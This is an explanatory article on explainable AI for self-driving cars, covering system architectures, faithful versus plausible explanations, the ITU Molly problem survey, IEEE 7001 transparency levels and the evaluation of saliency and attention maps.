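# Explainable autonomous driving: how self-driving cars account for events, surroundings and their own operation

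## What is an explainable driving system, and what is there to explain?

An explainable driving system consists of the hardware and software that drive a car without a human, and a way to give people reasons for what the car does. The subject belongs to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), research on making the results of AI systems understandable to people. Omeiza points out in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022) that much of the XAI literature deals with a single neural network. Self-driving cars fit awkwardly into that literature because they have many subsystems that interact to achieve a goal. Omeiza's thesis uses "explanation" for any intelligible information in text, speech or pictures that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome.

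In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car carrying one passenger along an empty road at night brakes hard from 50 km/h to walking pace, then drives on after a moment. The passenger wants to know whether something is wrong and whether it will happen again. An engineer at the company that built the system wants to know which piece of software triggered the braking, and on what input. If a cyclist had run into the back of the car, an investigator would ask what the system had registered at each moment and whether the brakes had followed the software's commands. The cause was a plume of steam from a manhole, which the software classified as a solid object. A woman was standing at a bus stop nearby, but her presence had no effect on the car.

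A passenger in an ordinary taxi can ask the driver to explain what the car is doing, but many journeys now have no driver. These driverless services correspond to Level 4 on the six-level scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which means that the vehicle does all the driving within a bounded area. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, the Alphabet company, ran such a service in 14 cities by September 2026, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports a further expansion in late October. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record…* (2026) gives Baidu's Apollo Go a footprint of 30 cities but does not separate driverless operation from testing; the service is fully driverless and commercial in Dubai and still on trial in London. *Waymo’s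 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives regulator's data for California alone, where Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. For the whole third quarter, the same data show 201 collisions, a count that includes any contact however minor, and 161,824 stops at which a remote team helped a car, and somebody may want an explanation for any of these events.

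### The parts of a driving system

Engineers usually divide driving into steps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes four steps, which are perception, localisation, planning and control. Omeiza adds system management, which covers data recording, faults and the interface with people. The table below lists prediction of what other road users will do as a separate step, because a wrong prediction can stop a car even when perception is correct. The right-hand column gives an invented example of how each step could cause the braking.

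| Step | What it does | How it could stop a car on an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds the road surface and the objects on it, using cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (laser ranging) | Steam registers as a solid object |
| Localisation | Works out where the car is, from satellite positioning and other sensor data | The estimated position jumps forward to a stop line |
| Prediction | Forecasts where other road users will be in the next few seconds | A parked car receives a high probability of pulling out |
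| Planning | Chooses the route, then the path and speed for the next few seconds | The planner applies a speed limit from roadworks that ended last week |
| Control | Turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands | The controller brakes far harder than the plan requires |
| System management | Monitors faults, records data, passes messages to people | A sensor fault triggers a backup function that slows the car |

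All six rows end in the same hard braking, so a record of the brakes alone is not enough to tell which case occurred. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a 2024 review, states more generally that because driving operations depend on one another, an explanation of control must also draw on perception and planning.

How far anyone can trace the cause depends on the system's design. In a modular system, separate components carry out the steps and pass on their results: a list of objects, an estimated position, a planned path. The engineer can check these results in order to find the first wrong one, which in the steam case is the object list. The planner worked correctly on bad input. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit modular designs with this traceability, but add that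 errors also pass from one component to the next and accumulate.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned model that maps sensor data to control commands or to a trajectory, which is the car's planned path and its timing. Training can then tune every internal stage towards good driving, and the stages share computation. The drawback is that the model need not contain anything like a list of objects. When the car brakes for steam, the model receives pixels and laser returns and outputs a braking command, but the very large set of numbers in between is unlabelled. According to the 2024 paper by Atakishiyev and colleagues, people in the car industry generally see this as a trade-off between safety and explainability.

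The trade-off is probably less rigid than it sounds. Some developers keep recognisable modules but train them jointly, with planning as the overall goal. Others add an extra output for people to read, such as a map that labels the road users in the scene. Engineers can inspect this map, but they then have to ask whether the driving output relied on it or the model merely learned to draw it alongside.

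The 2021 survey also formally defines an end-to-end control system. Let *E* be the set of possible environments and *A* the set of actions open to the car. A control system is a mapping *C*: *E* → *A*, and Atakishiyev and colleagues call it end-to-end if *C* is a total function, one that assigns an action to every environment in *E*. A modular system can also meet this condition, because the definition requires only that every environment have an action. It leaves out how the system gets from the environment to the action, which an explanation depends on.

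A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, can produce text about them, and outputs a driving action. Before it outputs a trajectory, it may write a reasoning trace, a passage about the scene and the decision. In the braking case, the trace might read "object in lane, slowing down", which a passenger can follow and an engineer can search for. The design does not guarantee that the trajectory depended on the trace, so the trace may not restore what the end-to-end design took away. Experiments are needed to test whether the trajectory depends on it. Researchers had already used language models to comment on driving. DriveGPT4 gives textual reasons for a vehicle's actions and answers questions about them, and LINGO-1 produces a live commentary. In their 2024 review of such models, Atakishiyev and colleagues warn of explanations that sound authoritative but are wrong.

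### Surroundings, event and operation

People who ask why the car braked may be asking about the surroundings, meaning what the system registered around the ego vehicle (the standard name for the car whose behaviour is in question). They may be asking about the event, meaning why the car slowed there instead of driving on. Or they may be asking about the operation of the driving system, meaning what it did internally and through the vehicle. This includes its position estimate, its plan, its throttle, brake and steering commands, and any faults or backup functions. The term "engine operations" here covers all of these as well as the motor.

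An account of the surroundings describes the system's picture of the road, which can be wrong. On the night of the steam, "Object 30 metres ahead" matched that picture but not the actual street. Explanations of events usually rely on such accounts. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, a framework paper from 2021, gives a typical example: "Changing predefined route because there is a traffic gridlock ahead." The route change is the event, and the gridlock is the part of the surroundings that explains it.

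Human experts talk in much the same way. In a field study for *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022), a driving instructor thought aloud in a research vehicle on city streets. He said what he observed, then what he planned, then made general remarks, with some comments on what would have happened if things had been different. One instructor is weak evidence for a general style, but the order is easy to recognise. It has no obvious place for the operation of the vehicle, which a driver seldom needs to mention when the car is working.

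A driving system does need an explanation, and the raw material for it looks quite unlike the instructor's talk. Slides by Gilpin show a few lines from the log of a car's controller area network, or CAN bus, the wiring over which its electronic units exchange messages. Each line holds a time stamp, a code for the part concerned and some values. At 93.795 seconds, the front wheels have a speed of 81.83 km/h and the rear wheels 24.24 km/h. These figures cannot both describe a car rolling normally along a road. Wheelspin, a bad sensor or a corrupted message could explain the difference, but the lines alone are not enough to tell which. A person or another piece of software has to work out the reason from the log.

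The boundaries between the three are loose. Omeiza asks that vehicles be able to explain what they have "seen", done and might do, a different division that treats possible future actions as a separate category. Keeping the vehicle's operation separate is useful when the machinery is at fault. If a failed sensor had caused the braking, a description of the surroundings could not have truthfully explained it.

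### Faithful, plausible and post hoc explanations

Suppose the passenger's screen had shown "Slowing for a pedestrian". The passenger would most likely have believed it, because the woman at the bus stop was visible and careful drivers slow down for pedestrians. This explanation is plausible, meaning that a person finds it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it does not correctly describe what caused the system's action. "Slowing for an object in the lane" would have been faithful but less convincing to a passenger who saw an empty lane.

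Faithfulness is also different from truth about the road. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S on a test site read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues (2024) discuss the case and imagine a dashboard message telling the occupants that the limit is 85 and the car is speeding up. The message would be faithful, because the misread number did cause the acceleration. It would also be false, which would make it useful, because anyone who knew the road would see what had gone wrong and could step in. A message about keeping pace with traffic would have hidden the fault.

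Motional, a developer that worked with MIT researchers to test a network called CW-Net on a self-driving car around Las Vegas, draws a similar distinction. It describes the network's explanations as "causally faithful" and contrasts them with natural-language explanations that people can understand but that may be inaccurate. This is the company's description of its own method, and it needs evidence from tests. A simple one is the counterfactual test, which changes one thing and checks whether the car's behaviour changes. If the car still brakes when the night drive is replayed without the woman at the bus stop, she was not the cause.

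A post hoc explanation is produced after a decision by a method that took no part in making it. The alternative, which the literature calls intrinsic, is a system simple or transparent enough for people to read the reason from its own workings, as with a short decision tree. Post hoc methods are attractive because developers can add them to a system that already drives well. But when the explainer is a separate model, it can misdescribe the driving system even if its own workings are transparent. Omeiza trained a tree-based model to predict a car's actions from recorded driving data and generated sentences from the tree. The model predicted the right action in 75 per cent of test cases. In the other quarter, its reasons could hardly be the car's, and even where the actions agreed, the tree might have chosen "stop" for a different reason.

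The term "post hoc" causes some confusion because writers also use it for any explanation that people receive after the drive. But a post hoc method can put a message on the passenger's screen within a second of the braking, and an engineer can read an intrinsic record of the decision a year later. "During the drive" and "afterwards" are clearer terms for timing. The 2024 paper by Atakishiyev and colleagues sets out a timescale that runs from milliseconds for a warning about a sudden obstacle, through seconds and minutes for detections and changes of route, to days or years for analysis after the trip.

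During the drive, the system can offer only what it has computed so far. "Slowing for an object ahead" is about the best explanation the passenger could get, since software that could recognise the plume as harmless steam would presumably not have braked. Afterwards, the engineer can go through the camera footage, see the manhole, and rerun the scene with changes. This later account will usually be more detailed and describe the street more accurately. But a person who now knows about the steam may attribute the braking to a reason the system never used, such as caution in poor visibility.

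### Origins of the field

Early work on explaining learned driving models was mostly visual. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues published a method for showing which pixels in a camera image contributed to a neural network's output, and tested it on an end-to-end driving task. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced a model that produced written reasons for a car's actions, along with BDD-X, a dataset of human-annotated driving video for training such models.

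Two surveys from 2021 organised the research on this subject. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, by Omeiza, Webb, Jirotka and Kunze, sorts studies by the operation they explain, from perception to system management, and by who might need the explanation. Omeiza later used it as the literature review of his thesis. Atakishiyev and colleagues released their survey in December 2021 and later revised it to include newer studies. In the revised version, 24 of the 38 studies in the summary table are for developers alone, so passengers were not yet the main audience.

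The survey by Atakishiyev and colleagues also defines explainable autonomous driving as AI-powered driving that keeps real-time decisions acceptably safe, provides explanations and transparency about actions in critical traffic situations, and obeys all traffic rules. This definition shows how closely the field tied explanation to public and regulatory approval, but it is both too strict and too loose. A car that exceeded the speed limit would not qualify, even if it explained why fully and accurately. Because the definition doesn't require explanations to be faithful, a car that gave convincing but invented reasons could qualify. A puzzling stop on an empty road might not need an explanation at all, since it might not count as a critical situation.

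By 2024 the same group was calling faithfulness paramount and arguing that explanations could help with safety analysis as well as trust. Other research has looked at how explanations are worded. *X-Blocks* (2026) uses several large language models to sort written explanations of driving by traffic context, then analyses how vocabulary and sentence structure vary between contexts. The aim is to help designers write explanations that people find easier to follow and to trust. A sentence about the woman at the bus stop could be both easy to follow and easy to trust.

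## What should a self-driving car be able to say about an event, and to whom?

Someone has to decide what an explanation must contain before anyone can word it well. In October 2020, a focus group on AI for driving at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, put that question to the public through a thought experiment called the Molly problem. A self-driving car with nobody inside hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. The group asked what should happen next.

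In the trolley problem, someone must choose who dies in an unavoidable crash. Molly's story is an alternative that involves no such choice. According to ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report on ethics and law, the story's creators deliberately gave few details so that respondents would think about the many ways such a crash could happen. Swissinfo's *On the road to regulating self-driving cars* quotes Bryn Balcombe, the focus group's chair, calling the story a way of "focusing people's minds on what information is important".

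### What the public expected

Matthias Uhl and Sebastian Krügel of the Technical University of Munich set up an online survey about Molly with the Autonomous Drivers Alliance, which Balcombe founded. The survey went out before an ITU panel discussion and had received 300 responses by the time of the discussion, according to AI for Good's article about it, *Self-driving cars*. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), a technical report on three test sites, tabulates the answers for 11 to 20 October 2020 but doesn't give the number of respondents.

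Most respondents expected the car to do what the law already asks of a human driver. Some 97 per cent expected the software to be aware of the collision, and 94 per cent expected it to stop at the site. They also expected it to recall when and where the crash happened, whether and when it detected Molly, what it took her to be, and what it did. At least 90 per cent said yes to each of these items, and 88 per cent wanted similar recall for near misses. In ITU's table, 72 per cent expected a ban on driving by software that lacks this ability, 12 per cent were against and 15 per cent were unsure. Krügel gave the first figure as 73 per cent at the panel, which looks like a rounding difference.

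These percentages are weak evidence about the public at large. Anyone could take the survey, and people who follow a UN event on AI probably care more about the subject than most. Because the respondents chose themselves, the margin of error for a random sample of 300, about five points either way on the 73 per cent, doesn't apply. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* calls the results preliminary. The organisers weren't neutral either. In a presentation to UN vehicle regulators that September, before the dates in the table, ITU (2020) used Molly's case to suggest that vehicle recorders should collect more data.

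The questions were also easy to agree with because recall appeared to cost nothing. In a separate survey described in ITU's 2021 report, respondents said they would pay for cars that stop, call the police and record a crash, but their willingness to pay was significantly lower than their preference for such cars.

The Molly survey does provide a usable list of recall items. All are questions of fact, such as when the software detected the girl, and none is about why it acted as it did. Balcombe (2022), in *AGI Road Safety*, presents the answers as strong expectations for explainable AI, but they support the case for good records more directly than the case for explanations.

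### The contents of an account

An invented version of the crash makes the list easier to check. The car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, on a wet street. Molly walks out from behind a parked van. At 15:42:10.0 the software detects an object 18 metres ahead but cannot classify it. It classifies the object as a pedestrian at 15:42:10.5, predicts a collision at 15:42:10.6 and commands the brakes at 15:42:10.7. The brakes take effect at 15:42:10.9, when Molly is 9 metres away, and slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the most the wet road allows. The car hits her at 15:42:12.3.

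The table lists what an account of this crash should contain. The percentages come from ITU's 2022 table, except the one for speed, which comes from Balcombe's slides. ITU's 2021 report supplies several of the items the survey left out, including the prediction of Molly's movements, the other objects on the road and the condition of the sensors. Times in the last column are seconds after 15:42.

| What the account must contain | Respondents who expected it | Data it needs | Answer for the invented crash |
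|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the collision | 99% | A signal that contact occurred, and an accurate clock | 12.3 s |
| Place | 99% | The position estimate, matched to a lane on the map | Mill Lane, northbound, beside a parked van |
| Speed at the collision | 98% | Wheel speeds | 11 km/h |
| Whether and when the software detected Molly | 96% for each | A log of tracked objects with times and positions | Yes, at 10.0 s, 18 m ahead |
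| Whether and when it detected her as a human | 91% and 90% | The object's class at each moment, with the software's confidence | Yes, at 10.5 s, 13 m ahead |
| When it identified the risk | 93% | Predicted paths, and the risk estimate that the planner used | 10.6 s, 12 m ahead |
| Whether it acted, when, and how | 98%, 97% and 96% | Brake and steering commands, and the car's measured response | Brake command at 10.7 s, effect from 10.9 s, no steering |
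| What it expected Molly to do | Not asked | Each successive prediction of her path | Stay at the kerb; from 10.6 s, cross |
| What else it was tracking | Not asked | The rest of the object log | An oncoming car, 25 m away at 10.7 s |
| Condition of the system | Not asked | Fault messages, sensor status, approved operating conditions | No faults, and rain within the approved conditions |
| Which options the planner rejected | Not asked | Candidate trajectories and their scores | A swerve into the oncoming lane |
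| What the car did afterwards | Not asked as a recall item | A log of movement, lights and calls | Stopped at 12.9 s, hazard lights on, emergency call at 14 s |

Much of this data has a standard format. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), a specification that the focus group approved, lists the data that driving systems should make available for safety monitoring. The core fields include the time in milliseconds, the vehicle's position and speed, and the location and class of each object around it. Further fields cover the steering angle and whether systems such as the emergency brake are engaged. The protocol also has a code for a risk of collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

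The format's field for an object's age runs only from 0 to 1,500 milliseconds. Molly had been in the object log for 2.3 seconds at impact, so an investigator would need the whole series of earlier messages to find out when the software first detected her. Separate monitoring software could also raise the risk code from distances alone while the planner still treated the road as clear. An account that gave the monitor's time as the moment the car recognised the danger would then be plausible but not faithful.

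The specification has no fields for the planner's predictions or for the trajectories it rejected. ITU designed the specification to work with any software architecture and to protect companies' intellectual property, so it mainly covers what the system perceived and did. That information is enough for most of the survey's items, but it is much less useful for finding out why the planner made a particular choice.

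Near misses need a further definition because there is no impact to mark which moment to save. The same specification offers an indicator based on the sideways, lengthways and vertical distances between the car and another road user. It signals an unsafe distance only if all three are below their minimum safe values at the same time, with at least 90 per cent confidence. The specification does not set those values. If the car had stopped 4 metres short of Molly, directly in front of her, the indicator would have flagged the event with a minimum lengthways distance of 5 metres but missed it with a minimum of 3 metres.

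### What, why, why not, what if, what next

Even a complete record may not answer a person's question, because the answer depends on how the question is phrased. In their 2021 survey, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues separate "what" questions from three kinds of question about causes: "why", "why not" and "what if". Guidance in *Explainability* by Omeiza and Kunze, two of the same researchers, adds "what next" questions about the car's plans.

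The car braked from 36 km/h and hit Molly, a pedestrian, at 11 km/h, 2.3 seconds after first detecting her.

"Why?" could mean "Why did the car brake?" or "Why did it hit Molly?" The car braked because its software predicted that Molly's path would cross the car's, and it hit her because it braked too late. A car moving at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 10 metres per second, slowing at 5 metres per second squared, the car needed 10 metres but had only 9. With *d* as the available distance, its speed at impact was the square root of *v*² − 2*ad*, or about 3.2 metres per second (11 km/h).

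A "why not" question compares what happened with an alternative, and the answer depends on which alternative. In the invented case, someone may ask why the car didn't brake at 10.0 seconds, when it first registered an object. It didn't brake because the prediction software treated unclassified objects at the kerb as if they would stay there. Someone else may ask why the car didn't swerve. The planner scored a swerve and rejected it because the oncoming car would have met it in the other lane in just over a second. That answer is faithful only if the planner actually compared the two trajectories. If it never generated the swerve, the correct answer is that it did not evaluate one, and citing the oncoming car would be a justification added afterwards.

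If the software had classified Molly as a pedestrian at once, every later step would have come half a second earlier, the brakes would have taken effect 14 metres from her, and the car would have stopped 4 metres short of her. At an approach speed of 30 km/h, with the same delays, it would have stopped about 3.5 metres short. These results assume that the software would otherwise have behaved the same way, which only a counterfactual test on the actual software could check. ITU's 2021 report recommends a similar test, an audit that runs the algorithms on Molly's case and variants of it.

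The answer to "What next?" changes from moment to moment. At 10.7 seconds, the plan was to brake in a straight line until the car stopped. After the collision, the plan was to stay in place with the hazard lights on and wait for help. Both are intentions that new information can change, so an account should give the time of the plan as well as its content.

Experiments can test which of these forms serves people best. In one user study that Omeiza and Kunze report, only the group that received "why not" explanations made more positive comments about trust after the experience than before it.

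### Who needs which account

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues divide the audience into end-users and the public, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. They expect lay users to be satisfied with explanations that need little background knowledge, while engineers want technical detail. The division is reasonable, but it groups safety drivers, who have only a moment to act, with passengers, who may have nothing to do. The table below separates these two groups and applies the revised division to the invented crash, this time with people on board.

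| Audience | What they need to know | Detail | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The car has hit someone, has stopped and is calling for help; whether to stay inside | One or two sentences, with more on request | Within seconds |
| Safety driver | There is someone ahead, and whether the car is already braking | A tone, or an outline around the person on a screen | Before the impact, in a fraction of a second |
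| Other road users | Whether the car has registered them and what it will do | A light or short message on the outside of the car | While they can still react |
| Engineer | Why classification took half a second, and whether it could happen again | Full logs, sensor recordings, software version, replays | Hours to days |
| Crash investigator | The sequence of events, the cause, and whether the data are complete | Full logs in a documented format, with raw recordings | Data secured at once, analysis over months |
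| Insurer | Who or what was in control, and how each party contributed | A short timeline with supporting data | Days to weeks |
| Regulator | Whether other cars share the fault, and whether the car kept to the terms of its approval | A summary, plus figures on similar events | Prompt notice of a serious crash, analysis later |

These groups differ more in how soon they need an explanation than in how much they know about the technology. Only 2.3 seconds passed between the first detection and the impact. A spoken sentence such as "Braking for a pedestrian who may step into the road" would take up most of that time, leaving even an expert safety driver unable to act on it. The same sentence would suit a passenger a moment later. An engineer can wait until the next day, but would find the sentence almost useless because it leaves out the half-second in which the software had no class for Molly.

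The engineer's account may also have to go outside the company. ITU's 2021 report gives the example of a faulty sensor. The car's manufacturer has to find out whether the sensor malfunctioned or the manufacturer used it wrongly. If the sensor malfunctioned, the manufacturer has to pass the information to the supplier, who must then look for a fault in production or software. A regulator is concerned with the other cars that run the same software. If that software predicts that unclassified objects at the kerb will stay there, those cars also put children behind vans at risk.

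Some people should get less than the full record, because the recordings show a child and perhaps passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. ITU's report suggests that a crash investigation would be a lawful reason to process such data, but notes that practices for sharing it are immature and that Molly's guardians would have to consent for her. An insurer probably needs only a timeline and a few images to settle a claim.

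Shorter accounts should come from the same record as the long one. A message to the passenger can leave out the delay in classifying the pedestrian without misleading anyone. But a claim that the car braked "as soon as the pedestrian appeared" would contradict the engineer's log, which records the delay.

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has tried to make these differences measurable. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7001; Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) covers vehicles as well as care robots and medical diagnosis systems. According to the IEEE, it sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency". These levels are based on the principle that people should always be able to find out how and why a system acted as it did.

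Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain that the draft defines separate levels for five groups, so a system does not receive one overall grade. The groups are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A car that stored everything in the table of contents above but gave no signal to people on the street would presumably do well for investigators and badly for bystanders. An average of the two would hide the poor result for bystanders, which a pedestrian needs to know about.

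A buyer or developer can use the levels to specify in advance how transparent a system must be for each group, and an assessor can use them later to grade the finished system. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* stresses that developers can determine compliance during design. Checking this early is sensible, because nobody can recover a prediction that the car never saved. According to the same page, recorder data from earlier crashes showed what went wrong but not why.

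The list of groups differs from the one Omeiza, Webb and colleagues use. It includes lawyers but has no separate group for developers, and insurers would have to go in another group. A more serious problem is that a function can be present and still give wrong answers. An assessor who pressed a "why" button in the car and received a clear sentence would confirm only that the button works. Checking whether the sentence was faithful would require a counterfactual test or a comparison with the planner's log.

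### Is the demand fair?

No human driver could give the account of Molly's crash above. A driver might remember that a child came out from behind a van, but sincerely misjudge the speed and the distance. Balcombe's slides reproduce Article 31 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires a driver involved in an accident to stop, keep the site safe and give their identity on request. If someone is hurt, the driver must also preserve traces and notify the police. The article does not require the driver to recall when they recognised a pedestrian. Most of the survey's respondents would therefore keep software off the road for lacking an ability that no licensed driver has.

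The comparison is fairer than it looks. A car already computes most of the items in the table to drive, so the main extra demand is to save them in a usable form. Investigators also know from their own experience roughly what people can see and how they react, but they have no similar experience to help them understand software that treats an unclassified child as a fixed object. A driver's lapse may be limited to that driver, but a software flaw is present in every car that runs the software, so explaining one crash can prevent others. This is a better reason to demand explanations than the survey's percentages.

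The objection that safety matters more than explanation is harder to answer. A city would be right to prefer a driving system that injured far fewer people than another, even if it gave poorer accounts of itself. Good recall would not have protected Molly from the collision. But it is hard to establish which system is safer. ITU's 2021 report warns that comparisons with human drivers are "fraught with challenges", and that automated driving may bring new types of collision which the public finds unacceptable even if total harm falls. Accounts of individual crashes might reveal such types, which would not show up in a low average.

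A car's safety record also depends on part of its account of events. Balcombe told Swissinfo that there were no standards for detecting collisions with pedestrians. If the car in the story had failed to register the impact and driven on, with no passenger and no witness, the crash might never have entered its record, and the car would have looked safer. Measuring safety therefore requires the time, place and speed of every collision. The case for recording predictions and rejected trajectories depends instead on whether they help engineers find and correct faults. Fluent explanations for passengers don't help with measuring safety or correcting faults, so they need separate evidence that they benefit passengers.

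## How can it show what it noticed in its surroundings?

A driving system detects an object when it registers its presence, for example by adding it to a list. It attends to the object when its calculations give that part of the scene a large weight. It acts because of the object only if it would have acted differently without it. On the night of the steam, the car very likely detected the woman at the bus stop, and a network with an attention mechanism might have given her a high weight, because people near the kerb often matter. She was not the reason the car braked, though, because it would have braked without her.

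A screen that draws a box around every road user shows a passenger whether the car has detected a cyclist, but not why the car stopped. Early attempts to show the cause added colour to the camera image.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The simplest kind uses a gradient. Let *x* be the image, as a long list of pixel values, and *S*(*x*) the output, such as a steering angle or a score for "stop". The map is

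*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

Software first runs the image through the network to get *S*. It then works backwards through the layers, using the same procedure that trains networks, to find how much *S* would change if each pixel value changed slightly. It colours the pixels with the largest effect brightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-input model, *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose map is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂).

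Gradients measure the effect of slight changes to pixels, so they can miss an object that matters. If a lorry fills the lane and the brake command is already at its maximum, small changes to the lorry's pixels don't change the command, and the gradient is close to zero over the object that made the car brake. Integrated Gradients, a later method, avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, where each value covers a region of the image, so it produces soft blobs instead of speckle. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives crisp outlines that people tend to like.

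All these maps show a location, but Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) object in *Driving the Wrong Way* that they do not show what the model has learned to represent there. A bright patch over a junction could reflect the colour of the traffic light, the van beneath it or the stop line. They also object that such maps pick out only the most prominent of the several factors behind a driving decision.

### Attention maps, and a first test of cause

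An attention map comes from weights that the model computes while it drives. The classic driving example is from Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their network shrinks each camera frame to 80 by 160 pixels, and five convolutional layers turn it into a grid of 10 by 20 cells with 64 numbers per cell. A further layer gives each cell *i* a score *f*ᵢ, based on the cell's contents and on a memory of earlier frames. The attention weight of the cell is then

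αᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

The network multiplies each cell's numbers by that cell's weight and predicts the steering from the result. To draw the map, the software enlarges the grid of weights eightfold, blurs it and lays it over the frame.

Because the 200 weights always add up to 1, a map can have bright patches even on an empty road. Kim and Canny also expected false alarms because the attention stage has to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs usually appear in the image, even though later layers may ignore it. To filter these out, their software scattered 500 points over the image, more densely where attention was high, and grouped the points into clusters. It drew an outline around each cluster, blacked out the pixels inside and ran the network again. If the steering prediction got no worse, the software deleted that patch from the map.

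On one dataset 62 per cent of the patches were spurious in this way, and on another 58 per cent, so more than half of what the map highlighted did not help explain the steering. Accuracy was about the same with and without attention. The average steering error on the first dataset was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it.

The percentages come from a small 2017 network that controlled only steering, and Kim and Canny left out frames in which the car was almost stationary. Blacking out pixels is also a crude edit, because a black shape on the road is unlike anything in the network's training data. But the best tests are still based on their procedure of changing the input and checking the output.

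### Sanity checks for heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

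Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and a combination of it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed as the network's learning was erased. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a trained model. A neat outline around a cyclist could therefore reassure an engineer even though a network with random weights, which could not drive, would produce the same outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects in images, a task closer to a car's perception.

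Two replies dispute how much failing a sanity check proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute these failures to the choice of images. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on a blank background, any sensible map will highlight the digit, whether the network is trained or random. They built tasks with several objects per image, only one of which determined the answer. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these tasks, highlighting the right object for the trained network and producing a clearly different map for the random one.

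The other reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), concerns the scoring. It proves that a map made of random noise gets a nearly perfect score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. It also shows that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the signal from the lower layers intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When Binder, Weber and colleagues covered up parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient methods that had beaten it in the sanity checks.

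Both replies accept that maps that ignore the model cannot explain it, but they undermine the use of the checks to rank methods. For driving, very sharp outlines deserve suspicion, but passing these checks is also weak evidence that a map explains the model, since noise can pass too.

Covering parts of an image is a more direct test, but the result depends on what fills the gap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews work that found that filling the gap with one fixed value can distort the result, because the network reacts to the odd patch as well as the missing content. More realistic fillings reduce the problem.

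*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best recent case for heat maps. The researchers made maps for three end-to-end planners that use six cameras. Their software searched for image regions that could reproduce the planned trajectory on their own and whose removal would change it a lot. So that nobody has to look at the maps, they then reduced each one to three numbers for how concentrated the planner's reliance was in a few pixels, in one part of a view, or in a few cameras.

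From these numbers, a simple statistical model could flag trajectories that would hit something with an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it gave a randomly chosen colliding trajectory a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based on the number and layout of visible objects scored only 0.55 to 0.64, so the maps carried information about the planner beyond how busy the street was. A score of 0.77 is too low for a warning system to rely on alone, and the planners ran on recorded scenes without controlling a car. Still, the result shows that a map can be useful to engineers even if it is a poor explanation for a passenger.

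### Reasons from a fixed list

Another approach is to have the model output the reasons for its decisions. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset for this purpose. It has 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 reasons applied, such as "traffic light is green" or "obstacle: person". The action labels describe what a driver could have done, which may differ from what the driver in the clip did.

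Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict both from the last frame of each clip. The training penalty was *L* = *L*_A + λ*L*_E, where *L*_A is the error on actions, *L*_E the error on reasons, and λ sets how much the reasons count. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

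F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network's overall action score was 0.675 when it learned actions alone (λ = 0) and 0.734 when it also learned the reasons (λ = 1), which suggests that learning the reasons helped it choose actions. Its score for the reasons was 0.422.

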